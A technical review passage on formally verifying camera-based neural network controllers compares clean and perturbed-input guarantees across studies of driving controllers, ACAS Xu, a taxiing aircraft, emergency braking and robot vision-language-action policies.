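A proof of robustness also guarantees the clean specification on clean images if the perturbed region contains the clean region and the robust specification is at least as strict as the clean one. The perturbed region contains the clean region if it consists of pixel balls around every clean image, but it may not if the balls surround only a finite sample, because other clean images can lie in the gaps between them.

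SEVIN's retrained decoders don't ensure that the augmented region contains the clean one, and the two may not even overlap. Both are surfaces of at most eight dimensions in a 5,120-dimensional space. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that an arbitrarily small random shift keeps two such surfaces from lining up, and surfaces with so few dimensions then don't intersect at all, as two lines in a room usually don't. An engineer who wants both guarantees has to prove them separately, because unless training happened to align the decoders exactly, the robust proof covers none of the images in the clean proof, even where the two sets look identical to a person.

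The inference from a proof to robustness can also fail because of the specification. Huang and colleagues, for instance, require only that a decision stay the same for all inputs near an image, so a decision that is wrong for all of them passes.

### The objection that worst-case changes never occur

A critic could still doubt that this matters, because rain and sensor noise aren't aimed at a controller's weakest direction. Tanay and Griffin note that a random disturbance in a high-dimensional space is unlikely to point straight at a nearby boundary. For a linear controller with n weights of equal size, the worst disturbance moves the output √(3n) times as far as typical random noise within the same limits, or 124 times as far with 5,120 pixels. Such a controller could tolerate random noise about 25 times larger than its worst-case limit, with a margin of five standard deviations. Katz and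 colleagues add that verification against bounded noise doesn't cover other variation a camera encounters, such as changes in lighting and skid marks on the runway.

The objection is a sound criticism of pixel balls when nobody is attacking the system and the noise is independent between pixels. But it concerns only the choice of perturbed region and gives no reason to think that a clean proof covers realistic disturbances. F fails when the left pixel alone becomes 0.01 brighter, which a reflection or uneven lens could cause. Natural disturbances affect many pixels in a coordinated way, so the calculation for independent noise doesn't apply to them, and whether they do harm depends on the controller. F tolerates uniform dimming as well as G does, but one of the two controllers that Parameshwaran and Wang tested met every clean specification and failed one when brightness varied by up to 20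 percent.

Rare failures also become likely over enough images. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces a million in a little over nine hours, so a disturbance with a one-in-a-million chance per image would occur about once in that time.

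## The same controllers verified on clean and on perturbed images

Parameshwaran and Wang checked five specifications on two driving controllers, first with clean images and then with disturbed ones. This is a small but direct test of how often a controller that passes the clean check also passes the robust one.

### Two driving controllers in a simulator

The two controllers are NvidiaNet and ResNet18, an 18-layer network designed for image classification. Both learned to steer from images and steering values that an autopilot produced on a custom track in CARLA, a driving simulator. Preprocessing removed most of the scene apart from the lane markings. The verifier α,β-CROWN checked each controller together with SEVIN's image decoder.

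The two safety specifications require that the controller not steer right on images that belong to left-hand steering, and not steer left on images that belong to right-hand steering. Each of the three performance specifications covers images from one range and requires the output to stay in that range. The ranges are −0.4 to −0.1, −0.1 to 0.1, and 0.1 to 0.4.

On clean regions, the verifier proved all five specifications for both controllers, taking between 0.37 and 0.82 seconds for each. The robust test had 50 checks, because NvidiaNet faced two levels of brightness variation and two of vertical motion blur, and ResNet18 faced three of each. The controllers passed 45 of them. These are the five failures:

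| Network | Disturbance | Level | Specification that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NvidiaNet | Brightness | 80–120% of original | Steering stays between 0.1 and 0.4 |
| NvidiaNet | Brightness | 60–140% | Steering stays between 0.1 and 0.4 |
| NvidiaNet | Motion blur | Kernels of 3 and 4 pixels | Steering stays between 0.1 and 0.4 |
| ResNet18 | Brightness | 50–150% | Steering stays between 0.1 and 0.4 |
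| ResNet18 | Brightness | 50–150% | No left steering on right-hand images |

All five failures involve steering right, while the mirror-image specifications for steering left passed everywhere. Parameshwaran and Wang do not discuss this difference. The autopilot may have been trained on fewer right-hand bends, or on sharper ones.

NvidiaNet still passed the safety specification for right-hand images at every level where it failed the narrower one. This means it steered in the correct direction but too little or too much, provided that the region for 0.1 to 0.4 lies inside the region for all right-hand steering. SEVIN's construction does not guarantee that. ResNet18's failure on direction looks more serious, but the right-hand region includes images of nearly straight road, where an output of −0.001 would be enough to fail.

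It is also unclear whether any of the five failures is a real steering error. Parameshwaran and Wang call a specification SAT if the tool can show that it holds and UNSAT otherwise, so UNSAT could mean that the verifier found a counterexample, ran out of time or computed bounds that were too loose. The results table gives a dash instead of a time for each failure, and the paper shows no image on which a controller steers wrongly. Unless a counterexample is decoded into such an image, it is safer to read UNSAT as "not proved".

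The paper's text also differs from its results table in two places. Parameshwaran and Wang write that NvidiaNet fails the 0.1 to 0.4 specification at both levels of both disturbances, but the table lists a 0.56-second proof at the lowest blur level. They also write that ResNet18 starts to fail at the highest level of both disturbances, but in the table it passes every blur check. The table is probably right, since it gives a time for each proof. If the text were right, there would be at least seven failures. A pass at the lowest blur level would not be surprising, because one of the two kernels at that level is a single pixel wide and leaves the image unchanged.

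### Whether the controller or the surrogate changed

A failure can also come from the autoencoder. Parameshwaran and Wang trained a separate one for each disturbed dataset, so the move from clean to darkened images also changes the decoder and the latent region. The same eight latent variables must encode lighting as well as the road, which may leave less detail about the bend, and the new region may contain odd images that the clean one did not. The paper doesn't report a test with the surrogate held fixed, which would be possible by using the clean decoder throughout and multiplying its image by a ninth input, the brightness factor. It also doesn't report the simpler check of dimming the recorded images and running the controllers on them.

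The autoencoder is a less likely explanation for the difference between the two controllers. The description suggests that both used the same autoencoder and the same region for each dataset. If so, NvidiaNet failed at the two lower brightness levels on a set of images where ResNet18 passed. At the levels where both networks were tested, NvidiaNet passed 17 of 20 checks and ResNet18 passed all 20. But there was only one trained network of each type, and retraining the same designs from different starting weights might reverse the order. The result is therefore weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that the ResNet18 architecture is more robust.

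The count of 45 passes may also be too high. The paper's formulas group images by the controller's own output. If the team grouped them this way, a darkened image of a right-hand bend would count as a correct left turn when the controller steered left. But the paper's description of the data suggests that the team used the autopilot's labels instead.

Parameshwaran and Wang also checked the two safety specifications directly on the 5,120 pixels, using the brightness dataset. Both controllers passed, but each check took 3.2 to 5.0 seconds, about 7 to 11 times as long as SEVIN took at its lowest brightness level. The description of the pixel region can be read in two ways, so it is unclear what this comparison measures.

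On one reading, a single box encloses all the left-hand images and another encloses all the right-hand ones. Those boxes would overlap heavily, and the controller would have to output exactly zero in the overlap. A trained network would almost certainly fail to do this, so the reported proofs are implausible on this reading. On the other reading, each image has its own small box. The proofs would then cover separate neighbourhoods with gaps between them, whereas SEVIN's region is continuous. The reported time could then be for one image or for all of them. SEVIN's times exclude autoencoder training.

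### Aircraft advisories: large regions and single points

Researchers had already compared the two kinds of property on ACAS Xu, whose networks receive five numbers instead of an image. The 45 networks were a prototype replacement for a 2-gigabyte lookup table and together take up less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Guy Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of the networks instead. (Guy Katz is not the Sydney Katz of the taxiing study.) Their verifier, also called Reluplex, postpones splitting neurons as long as possible. Often it had to split only about a tenth of them before the bounds fixed all the others.

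Reluplex checked ten properties, each covering a region of states. One property requires that the network not rate "clear of conflict" as the best advisory when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching, and both aircraft are flying fast. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied. Across all ten properties, it checked 171 combinations of a network and a property. It proved the property in 130 of them, refuted it in 36 and left 5 undecided.

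Of the 36 refutations, 35 concern the property that "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. The team later judged violations of this property acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so the fault in those cases lay in the specification. The last refutation exposed a real discrepancy between a network and the lookup table. This discrepancy had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining.

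Katz and colleagues tested the local robustness of one of the networks at five arbitrary input points. They checked whether the best advisory stays the same when every input may change by up to δ, for five values of δ from 0.01 to 0.1. (The inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so a single δ presumably refers to rescaled values.) At three points the network was robust for every δ. At the other two it was robust up to 0.025 and had counterexamples from 0.05 upward. In total, the 25 checks produced 19 proofs and 6 counterexamples. Verification also took far longer for larger δ. For one of the input points, the time rose from 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 to about four hours at δ = 0.1.

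Unlike in the image case, a region of ACAS Xu states has volume in all five dimensions, so a proof over it already covers small measurement errors, as long as the erroneous reading stays inside the region. The robustness test fails more often because it requires the same advisory throughout, while the region property above only excludes one advisory. Some of the six counterexamples may be correct behaviour, if the point lies close to a boundary where the right advisory changes.

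*Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up by the same team, raised this problem and proposed instead that every advisory's score change by less than a tolerance ε. With the same network, the same five points and δ fixed at 0.018, raising ε alone increased the number of points that passed from three at 0.01 to four at 0.02 and all five at 0.03. The paper also defined a global version, which compares any two nearby inputs in a region. This version requires two copies of the network in one problem, and Reluplex could handle it only for networks with a few dozen neurons.

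Verifiers have since become much faster at checking single decisions of these networks. Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per network to prove the first of the ten properties. In Kaulen and colleagues' detailed results from the 2025 competition, the fastest tool took between 1.4 and 2.9 seconds for each of about ten consecutive ACAS Xu proofs.

However, the proofs have not made the system safe. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied whole encounters under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory at once and an intruder that flies straight. They worked backwards from near-collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet at the same altitude, to states where the aircraft were still out of the system's range. They found encounters in which the original networks fail to prevent a collision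 even without any disturbance.

### Robot policies too large to verify

The controllers that have attracted the most attention recently are far too large for these tools to verify. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot arm. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested six such policies, some of which also learn to predict how the scene will change. The policies have between 2 billion and 12.4 billion parameters, while VGG16, the largest network in the competition results above, has 138 million. Researchers therefore run these policies on many simulated tasks and count the successes, so the figures below are test results, not proofs.

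Most of the tests build on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) created 10,030 altered versions of these tasks, changing the camera, the arm's starting pose, the lighting, the background, the object layout, the image noise or the wording of the instruction. Later papers reuse these altered tasks, including *RoboSeed* (2026), which reports on the ABot-M0 policy, and *ΔWAM* (2026), which introduces the ΔWAM policy. The table gives success rates in percent on the original tasks and under four of the changes.

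| Policy | Tested in | Original | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | Fei and colleagues | 95.2 | 1.8 | 46.2 | 69.0 | 31.9 |
| π0 | Fei and colleagues | 94.2 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 85.0 | 68.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Fei and colleagues | 97.1 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 88.7 | 74.2 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | Wang and colleagues | 98.1 | 40.2 | 55.6 | 94.5 | 75.9 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | Wang and colleagues | 97.9 | 64.4 | 38.4 | 94.9 | 74.9 |
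| π0.5 | Wang and colleagues | 96.5 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 96.8 | 86.5 |
| ABot-M0 | *RoboSeed* | 96.8 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 94.9 | 79.1 |
| ΔWAM | *ΔWAM* | 98.2 | 60.9 | 96.2 | 86.8 | 58.4 |

Fei and colleagues describe the perturbations behind the steepest drops as modest, which is debatable because the camera in their set can move between 15 and 75 degrees around the scene, or to twice its original distance. They sorted the tasks into five difficulty levels by how often four existing policies succeeded on them. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports that its policy falls from 80.4 percent at the first level to 53.3 percent at the fifth, but part of this decline is due to how the levels were defined.

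Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, set their five levels by physical size, which makes the decline in success rate easier to interpret. They changed only the robot's hardware and setup, for example twisting a camera mount by 2 degrees at the first level and 25 at the fifth. They also confirmed that each altered condition was still solvable, either by one of the tested policies or by a controller that knew about the change. Eight policies together succeeded in 93.2 percent of unaltered episodes, and the rate fell to 91.4, 84.5, 76.7, 59.1 and 50.9 percent through the five levels.

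A drop this large is avoidable. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) reports a 95.8 percent success rate on LIBERO-Plus tasks for a system that watches a video demonstration and then locates every object in its own camera images. The sample was small, apparently 120 of the 10,030 tasks, but the system solved at least 88 percent of the tasks under every type of change.

A policy can also tolerate a disturbance because it ignores the input being disturbed. OpenVLA-OFT performed fairly well when Fei and colleagues reworded its instructions, but its success on one group of tasks also hardly changed when they deleted the instructions altogether. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and in the runs they examined the policy usually went for the original object. The policy was largely ignoring its instructions, yet it would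 count as robust under a specification that only requires its behaviour to stay the same.

### How large the difference is

The loss from clean to perturbed conditions varies widely across experiments. In SEVIN's experiment, the share of passed checks fell from 100 to 90 percent, while π0's success rate fell by 80 percentage points when the camera moved and π0.5's did not fall when the lighting changed. These percentages also measure different things. A specification fails if a single image in the region violates it, so a controller could fail every robust check and still steer correctly on nearly all perturbed images. A robot's success rate is an average over episodes, each consisting of many decisions, and a moved camera affects all of them.

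Clean results are little help in predicting which network will lose the most under perturbation. Both of SEVIN's controllers had perfect clean results. The six policies that Wang and colleagues tested were within 1.6 percentage points of each other on the original tasks, but up to 14.6 points apart when averaged over six types of change. π0.5 had the lowest clean average and the highest perturbed one. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the highest clean average and the fifth-highest perturbed one, though the team lists its results as still awaiting verification. Six policies are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a clean ranking can be misleading. Design details can matter more than clean performance. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera succeeded on 95.3 percent of the original tasks, almost as many as the full version. When the main camera moved, it succeeded on only 10.4 percent,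 compared with 56.4 percent for the full version.

The results also depend on the property being checked. Four of SEVIN's five failures were on the same narrow steering range, and the fifth was on direction. In the tests by Cui and colleagues, all eight policies did 5 to 18 percentage points worse on the suite of long tasks than on the other three suites at the middle level of disturbance. Long tasks are usually harder without disturbances too, so the disturbance accounts for only part of that gap.

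In the robot tests, the kind of perturbation makes the largest difference. Wang and colleagues' six policies averaged 95.4 percent success under changed lighting and 58.3 percent under changed camera views. They suggest that a new viewpoint, unlike a change of light, alters the relation between what the image shows and where the arm must go. But the order of difficulty varies by controller. SEVIN's networks had more trouble with brightness than with blur. Cui and colleagues found that the policy X-VLA kept 96.8 percent success when a calibration error rotated all its movements, but only 29.5 percent when the camera moved. Another policy, π0.5, scored about 75 percent in both cases.

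Robustness to one disturbance also transferred poorly to others. Cui and colleagues compared OpenVLA-OFT with a version trained further on LIBERO-Plus's perturbations. The extra training raised the success rate from 59.0 to 78.7 percent when the camera was moved. Under the calibration error, which does not alter the image, the success rate was 67.3 percent without the extra training and 66.3 percent with it.

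## Guarantees over time, when each action affects the next image

A proof about single decisions doesn't show that an aircraft stays on the runway or that a car stops in time. That takes a closed-loop guarantee, which covers whole trajectories and has this form:

for every starting state s₀ in S₀, every allowed sequence of images and every time t up to T, the state sₜ lies outside U.

U is the set of unsafe states, such as positions off the runway, and T is the period that the proof covers. One turn of the loop is

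sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, F(g(sₜ, zₜ) + rₜ)),

where f is a model of how the vehicle moves, F is the controller, g is the surrogate that produces the image, and zₜ holds its latent values. The disturbance rₜ separates the two kinds of guarantee. In a clean guarantee it is zero at every step. A robust guarantee must hold for every sequence r₀, r₁, r₂, … within a stated limit.

### One bad estimate and many

The taxiing aircraft shows why a bad action can be harmless once but harmful when repeated. The aircraft rolls at 5 metres a second and steers by −0.74p − 0.44θ degrees, where p and θ are its estimated position in metres and heading error in degrees. At that speed, with its front and back wheels 5 metres apart, one degree of steering turns it about one degree a second.

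Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline, points straight ahead and takes one image a second. If the position estimate from one image is wrong by 5 metres and all later estimates are exact, the aircraft steers 3.7 degrees to one side for a second and then corrects itself. It stays within 0.6 metres of the centreline, and the runway's edge is 10 metres away.

If every position estimate is off by 5 metres in the same direction, the aircraft drifts sideways for about 20 seconds and settles 5 metres from the centreline, where the faulty estimate is zero. A steady heading error of 10 degrees similarly shifts the resting position by 0.44 × 10/0.74 = 5.9 metres. The aircraft would stay within the edge with either error alone, but both together would steer it towards a point 10.9 metres from the centreline, beyond the edge.

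A specification for single decisions can't distinguish a position error that lasts one second from one that lasts twenty, because the first wrong steering angle is 3.7 degrees in both cases.

### From cells to reachable sets

In the taxiing study, Katz and colleagues turned their bounds on the steering angle in each of the 16,384 cells into a closed-loop proof. They first computed where the aircraft can go next from each cell. If a cell covers positions from p_min to p_max and headings from θ_min to θ_max, the largest possible next position and heading are

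p_max + vΔt sin θ_max and θ_max + (v/L)Δt tan φ_max,

where v is the speed, L the distance between the wheels, Δt the time step and φ_max the largest steering angle. The smallest values follow in the same way. These four numbers define a rectangle, and every cell that overlaps it counts as a possible successor.

The result is a finite list of which cells can follow which. The program can search this list forward or backward without using the network again. Forward analysis starts with the cells that overlap S₀, moves to all their successors, and repeats. If the set of cells stops changing, it contains the state at every later time, so T can be unlimited. Backward analysis marks the unsafe cells, then repeatedly marks every cell that has a marked successor until it finds no more. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell can never reach an unsafe one.

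A marked cell may still be safe. The rectangles are larger than the true sets of next states, so a chain of cells can lead off the runway even when no real trajectory follows it.

### How the error accumulates

For example, a controller meant to bring a single number x to zero could subtract x/2 at each step, halving x. If x starts in [0, 1], the true reachable sets are [0, 0.5], then [0, 0.25], and so on.

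A method that uses only the range of x and the range of the action overestimates the range of the next x. With x in [0, 1], the controller subtracts between 0 and 0.5, so the method computes a new range of [−0.5, 1]. One step later, it computes [−1, 1.25]. The computed interval widens by half at every step, although the true one shrinks by half, because the method combines large values of x with small corrections that the controller applies only to small values.

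Dividing the range of x into cells limits the overestimate. With cells of width 0.1, each cell gets its own range of actions, and the computed set shrinks to [−0.1, 0.2] after four steps. It then stays there, even though x tends to zero, because rounding out to whole cells at every step adds as much as the controller takes away.

Cai and colleagues call these two effects one-step error and multi-step error, and they reduce each separately. To reduce one-step error, they join the model of motion to the generator and the controller, so the analysis tracks which action belongs to which state. For the taxiing aircraft, they first tried adding the motion model as another layer and running α,β-CROWN on the combined network. That failed because the loose initial bounds allowed the steering angle to reach 90 degrees, where the tangent is infinite. They succeeded with another verifier, nnenum, which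 computes the exact outputs of a ReLU network together with the inputs that produce them. From one sample cell, the original method gave 18 possible successors and the new method gave 13.

Unrolling reduces the error that builds up over several steps. It chains two or three copies of the generator, controller and motion model into one long network and bounds the state only at the end, so it rounds out to whole cells less often. After two steps from the same sample cell, the original method reached 55 cells, the joined method 40 and the unrolled method 25. But the longer network is much harder to verify, partly because each added step has its own latent variables. For the taxiing aircraft, computing time rose from 51 hours to 3,955 hours.

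*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of undecided cell and treats them differently. A mixed cell contains some starting states that meet the requirement and others that violate it. No method can prove the whole cell, so the program has to cut it along the boundary between the two groups. In a loose cell, all the states behave alike, but the computed set is too wide to show it. In camera-based systems this width comes mostly from the images, so the program runs a few simulations to find the state variable that most changes the controller's actions, then cuts the cell along that variable.

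That variable isn't always obvious. When a controller balances a pole on a cart, the cart's speed hardly affects whether the pole falls and doesn't show in a single picture. But it affects where the cart appears in the following pictures, and so changes the later actions. With a fixed amount of computation, this rule left 8.2 percent of the pole-balancing states undecided, compared with 21.9 percent when the program halved every variable.

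Latent variables also widen the computed sets. Geng and colleagues ran the same verifier on a generator with two latent variables and on their own decoder, which has none. In the pole-balancing task, the interval for the safety margin was 69 times as wide with the generator as with the decoder. On three other tasks, including one with a braking car, it was about 2 to 4 times as wide.

### The taxiing aircraft in three studies

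Three groups have studied the taxiing aircraft over time with the same steering rule, and their results differ because they allowed for different things going wrong.

Katz and colleagues allowed every image their generator can produce, with no added disturbance. They used backward analysis to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position between the edges if its heading error is reasonably small. In the undecided cells, the aircraft is near an edge and heading outward, probably with no room left to turn. Forward analysis started from all positions within 10 metres of the centreline and all headings within 10 degrees. The computed set shrank to a small region near the centre and stopped changing after 16 seconds, so the aircraft remains there from then on.

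The second result doesn't imply the first. Even with perfect estimates, an aircraft that starts 9.9 metres out and points 10 degrees further outward crosses the runway's edge before the controller brings it back. The convergence proof covers this start, but it establishes only where the aircraft ends up, not that it stays on the runway.

When Cai and colleagues repeated the forward analysis with the original method, the set took 22 seconds to settle at 661 cells, or 4 percent of the grid. With their unrolled version, the set took 26 seconds to settle because it shrank further, to 240 cells. On a grid with cells twice as long and twice as wide, the unrolled version still proved that the aircraft stays on the runway, but the original method could not because its set extended past the runway's edge.

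Lin and colleagues left out the images and allowed errors in the estimates of position and heading. Their method, RoVer-CoRe, gives each state a value, the smallest distance to the runway's edge that the aircraft will reach if the errors are as harmful as possible at every moment. A positive value means the state is safe. The method computes these values backward from the end of a 20-second period. The steering rule is simple enough for the method to find the worst error at each state exactly, instead of bounding it.

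To choose realistic error limits, the team measured a network's errors on simulated runway images and set the limits to contain a given share of them. An aircraft that starts on the centreline and points straight ahead is safe when the limits contain 99.68 percent of the observed errors, but when they contain 99.7 percent, some sequence of errors within the limits drives it off the runway.

The higher percentage covers only two more errors in every ten thousand, but it may require much wider limits because the rarest errors are usually the largest. The exact threshold is also uncertain because the program works on a grid of about a million points.

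The 99.68 percent figure is the share of estimates with errors inside the limits, not the share of time the aircraft is safe. With one image a second and independent errors, about 6 percent of 20-second runs would contain at least one error outside the limits, and the theorem does not cover those runs. Most of them would probably still be safe, because a single bad estimate moves the aircraft so little. When all the errors stay inside the limits, the theorem covers even the most harmful sequence of errors over the whole 20 seconds, which ordinary noise would almost never produce.

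*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) disturbs the images themselves. The paper is mainly about a protective filter, but it also shows a run without the filter, in which the aircraft used the estimating network from the taxiing study and images from a flight simulator. An attacker could change each pixel of the processed 8-by-16 image by up to 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image), and the aircraft left the runway.

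| | Katz and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Rober and colleagues, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can vary | Generated images with two latent variables | Errors in estimated position and heading | Each pixel, by up to 0.021 |
| Starting states | The whole grid | One state on the centreline, for the stated result | One |
| Steering updates | Once a second | Continuous | Every 0.1 seconds |
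| Steering limit | None | None | 12 degrees either way |
| Other disturbances | None | None | Small pushes on position and heading |
| Period | Unlimited | 20 seconds | One run |
| Result | Proof for most starting states | Proof at 99.68 percent, failure at 99.7 | One failure |

The papers use the same steering gains, but Lin and colleagues measure angles in radians rather than degrees, so they write −0.013 in place of −0.74. The heading gain of −0.44 is the same in either unit.

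The first and third studies come closest to showing, for whole trajectories, that a guarantee on clean inputs does not imply one on perturbed inputs. They share a network and a steering rule, but one proves safety and the other reports a failure. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because the failing run used simulator images, which the proof doesn't strictly cover, and ten times as many steering updates. Its starting state may also lie outside the region that Katz and colleagues proved safe.

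The additional pushes explain little of the failure. The largest turning push is 0.01 radians a second, and under the steering rule a steady push of that size shifts the aircraft by about 0.8 metres. The sideways push adds less than 0.2 metres. Therefore, most of the 10 metres must come from the altered pixels, unless the run began close to the edge.

The second study is harder to relate to the other two. Its limits apply to estimates, and nobody has reported how large an estimation error a pixel change of 0.021 can cause at each point of the runway. Its images also came from a separate NASA dataset, so it may have used a different network.

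### Emergency braking

In the second common test problem, a car must stop before hitting a stationary vehicle. The state is the distance to that vehicle, up to 60 metres, and the car's speed, up to 30 metres a second. Cai and colleagues divided these ranges into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres a second. The controller receives a generated grayscale image of 32 by 32 pixels and the true speed, and sets the brake 20 times a second.

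In 3,463 of the cells, a simulation from at least one point ended in a crash. The remaining 6,537 might be provably safe, but analysis one step at a time did not prove any of them safe, not even those where the car is almost stationary and 60 metres away.

The cause is multi-step error. In one step of 0.05 seconds, a car in the slowest row of cells moves at most 1.5 centimetres. That can be enough to cross into the next cell, and the program then treats all of that cell as reachable, including the end nearest the obstacle. From there, the car can cross into another cell at the next step. Unless it brakes hard enough to stop within one step, it also stays in the slowest row. In the analysis, a car moving at under 0.3 metres a second can therefore advance 0.6 metres every step, equivalent to 12 metres a second, until it hits the obstacle.

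Unrolling two steps proved 384 cells and unrolling three proved 2,669. The other 3,868 cells, or 38.7 percent of the grid, remained undecided.

The proofs became easier when the controller made fewer decisions per second. At 10 decisions a second instead of 20, simulations found crashes in 1.7 percent more cells, because the car reacts later. But the car also moves further between decisions, so rounding matters less, and the undecided share of cells fell to 7.4 percent, then to 3.5 percent at 5 decisions a second. The share of proved cells therefore doesn't measure how well a controller drives, since the slower controller drove worse but had more proved cells.

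Akinwande and colleagues have since decided every cell of the original 20-decision version. They proved 6,536 cells safe over a period of 11.9 seconds and found a failure in 3,464. All but one of the 3,868 previously undecided cells were safe, so the gap came almost entirely from the earlier method's weakness rather than the controller's.

Their procedure first searches each cell for a crash. It then tries forward analysis, which proved 2,208 cells, and another 551 with tighter bounds and smaller cells. Unrolling added only three, and the team doesn't yet know why it helped so little. Backward analysis proved the remaining 3,774. It works backward from the crash to find the states that could lead to it, and shows that none of them are in the set that forward analysis computed for some intermediate moment, so neither analysis accumulates error over the whole period.

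The full computation took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, nearly all of it on previously undecided cells. The bounding software uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and the team does not claim that its rounding errors are harmless.

These 3,464 failures occur on clean images, but most of them are due to the car's limited braking. The strongest possible braking in this model is 7.93 metres per second squared, so a car at 30 metres a second needs about 57 metres to stop. States from which no controller could stop in time fill about 32 percent of the grid. Cells with failures make up 34.6 percent, and some of those are boundary cells that also contain safe states, so the controller brakes almost as well as the car allows.

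Near that boundary, a single bad action matters because a car with just enough room to stop has no time to correct a mistake, whereas the taxiing aircraft usually does. If a car at 20 metres a second misses one braking command, it needs about 0.7 metres more to stop, which is more than the length of a cell.

For the colour version of the problem, Akinwande and colleagues used their own world model as the surrogate, because the older colour generator did not fit in the processor's memory. They proved 4,677 cells safe, found failures in 3,498 and left 1,825 undecided, nearly all because the computation had not reached them yet. These results apply to a modified controller. The original estimates distance with an attention network, which is hard for verifiers to bound, so the team replaced it with a simpler convolutional network. In a test with a 10-hour limit, they proved 120 cells with the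 convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. The convolutional network was less accurate, with an average error of 0.38 metres against 0.17 for the attention network.

The surrogates' latent values can change at every step in both problems. In the colour version, the sun can therefore jump from the horizon to overhead and back within a tenth of a second. A proof that covers such jumps also covers a steady sun. But the controller must then handle more than it would in reality, so a cell can stay undecided, or even show a failure, because of a sequence of images that no drive would produce.

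### Disturbances spread over time

A single number, ε, can limit the disturbance to one image. A trajectory contains many images, so an engineer has to decide how the limit applies to all of them. The most common choice, which Rober and colleagues use, is the same ε at every step. This suits a camera with constant noise or an attacker with lasting access.

Another choice is to limit the sum of the sizes of r₀, r₁, r₂, … over the whole trajectory to a total budget B. For the taxiing aircraft, position errors that total 5 metres move it by at most 0.6 metres, while errors of up to 5 metres at every step can move it by about 5 metres. The 0.6-metre bound holds whether the error comes all at once or in small parts, because the effects add up at small angles.

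A proof for disturbances of up to ε at every step also covers every total budget up to ε, since no single disturbance can be larger than the total. But a proof for a total budget B covers equal disturbances at every step only up to B divided by the number of steps, which is B/238 in the braking problem.

The limit can also change over time. Lin and colleagues study a lunar rover that tracks its own movement with a camera in the dark. The rover's position error can grow by 0.1 metres a second until it switches on its headlights, which resets the error to zero. They also ran 10,000 simulations with random errors from each starting state, but these missed many of the unsafe states that the worst-case analysis found.

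In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) looked for the most likely sequence of image disturbances that would make a controller fail. They tested an earlier controller for the taxiing aircraft. It used the same network that Katz and colleagues later verified, but with different steering gains. In 400 simulated runs on undisturbed images, under four cloud conditions, the aircraft was never more than about a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds.

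A search program then disturbed one image per second. With changes of up to 0.02 per pixel, the aircraft never got more than 5 metres from the centreline. At 0.027 the program still found no failure, and at 0.028 it found one that took 26 steps. At 0.040 it could push the aircraft steadily to the left and off the taxiway in 11 steps.

Between these levels the failure was less obvious. At 0.035, a steady push to the left was not enough to take the aircraft off the taxiway, but a right turn followed by a sharp left was. In longer sequences, the aircraft swung back and forth across the centreline until it went over the edge. None of these actions looks disastrous alone, so checking decisions one at a time would give no reason to flag them.

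The network was easiest to mislead where the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. When the team replayed one failing policy from other points along the taxiway, the runs that crossed in a gap reached the edge and the others did not. Random disturbances were much less effective. Even when the program applied the most effective of 5,000 random disturbances to each image, with changes of up to 0.035, the aircraft stayed within 5 metres of the centreline.

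Julian and colleagues rank the failing sequences by multiplying the likelihoods of the individual disturbances, taken from a bell curve centred on zero. This makes 11 steps at 0.040 likelier than 26 steps at 0.028, because a long sequence needs more unlikely events. But the ranking depends on the unit used for the disturbances. The published scores are consistent with a standard deviation of 0.01 and disturbances measured in standard deviations. If the disturbances are measured in brightness instead, the same bell curve is a hundred times higher, each step lowers the score much less, and the 26-step sequence becomes the likelier one. The choice of unit doesn't affect the ranking of sequences of equal length.

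### The least noise that causes a failure

A search that finds no failure at 0.027 doesn't prove that none exists. For a controller that chooses between a few discrete actions, such as the turn advisories of ACAS Xu, a program can compute the smallest noise level that can cause a failure. From any state, a verifier can determine how much noise it would take to make the controller choose each of the other actions. The noise level of a trajectory is the largest amount that any of its steps requires. A program that examines trajectories in order of increasing noise level can stop at the first failure, because it has already found every trajectory with a lower level to be safe.

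The result is a robust closed-loop guarantee with the largest possible ε, up to the precision of the search. It holds for one starting state and a limited number of steps, and the number of possible trajectories grows quickly with the number of steps and actions. A program can only sample from a whole region of starting states, so it cannot give the guarantee for the region.

For ACAS Xu, the lowest threshold found in this way is 0.63 percent of the range of each disturbed input. Most of the failures occur only with noise at more than three quarters of the steps in the encounter, and none results from a single wrong reading. For one pole-balancing controller, the threshold is 1.6 percent, but two well-known attack methods found no failure below 10 percent. Relying on those attacks would therefore overestimate the controller's robustness by a factor of about six.

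## Building controllers whose guarantee covers perturbations

An engineer can change a controller to make a guarantee for perturbed inputs easier to prove. The engineer can train it against the worst-case perturbation, design the control law to tolerate a bounded measurement error, or add a filter that checks each action before the vehicle carries it out. All of these methods reduce accuracy or speed, or add computing time.

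### Training against the worst disturbance

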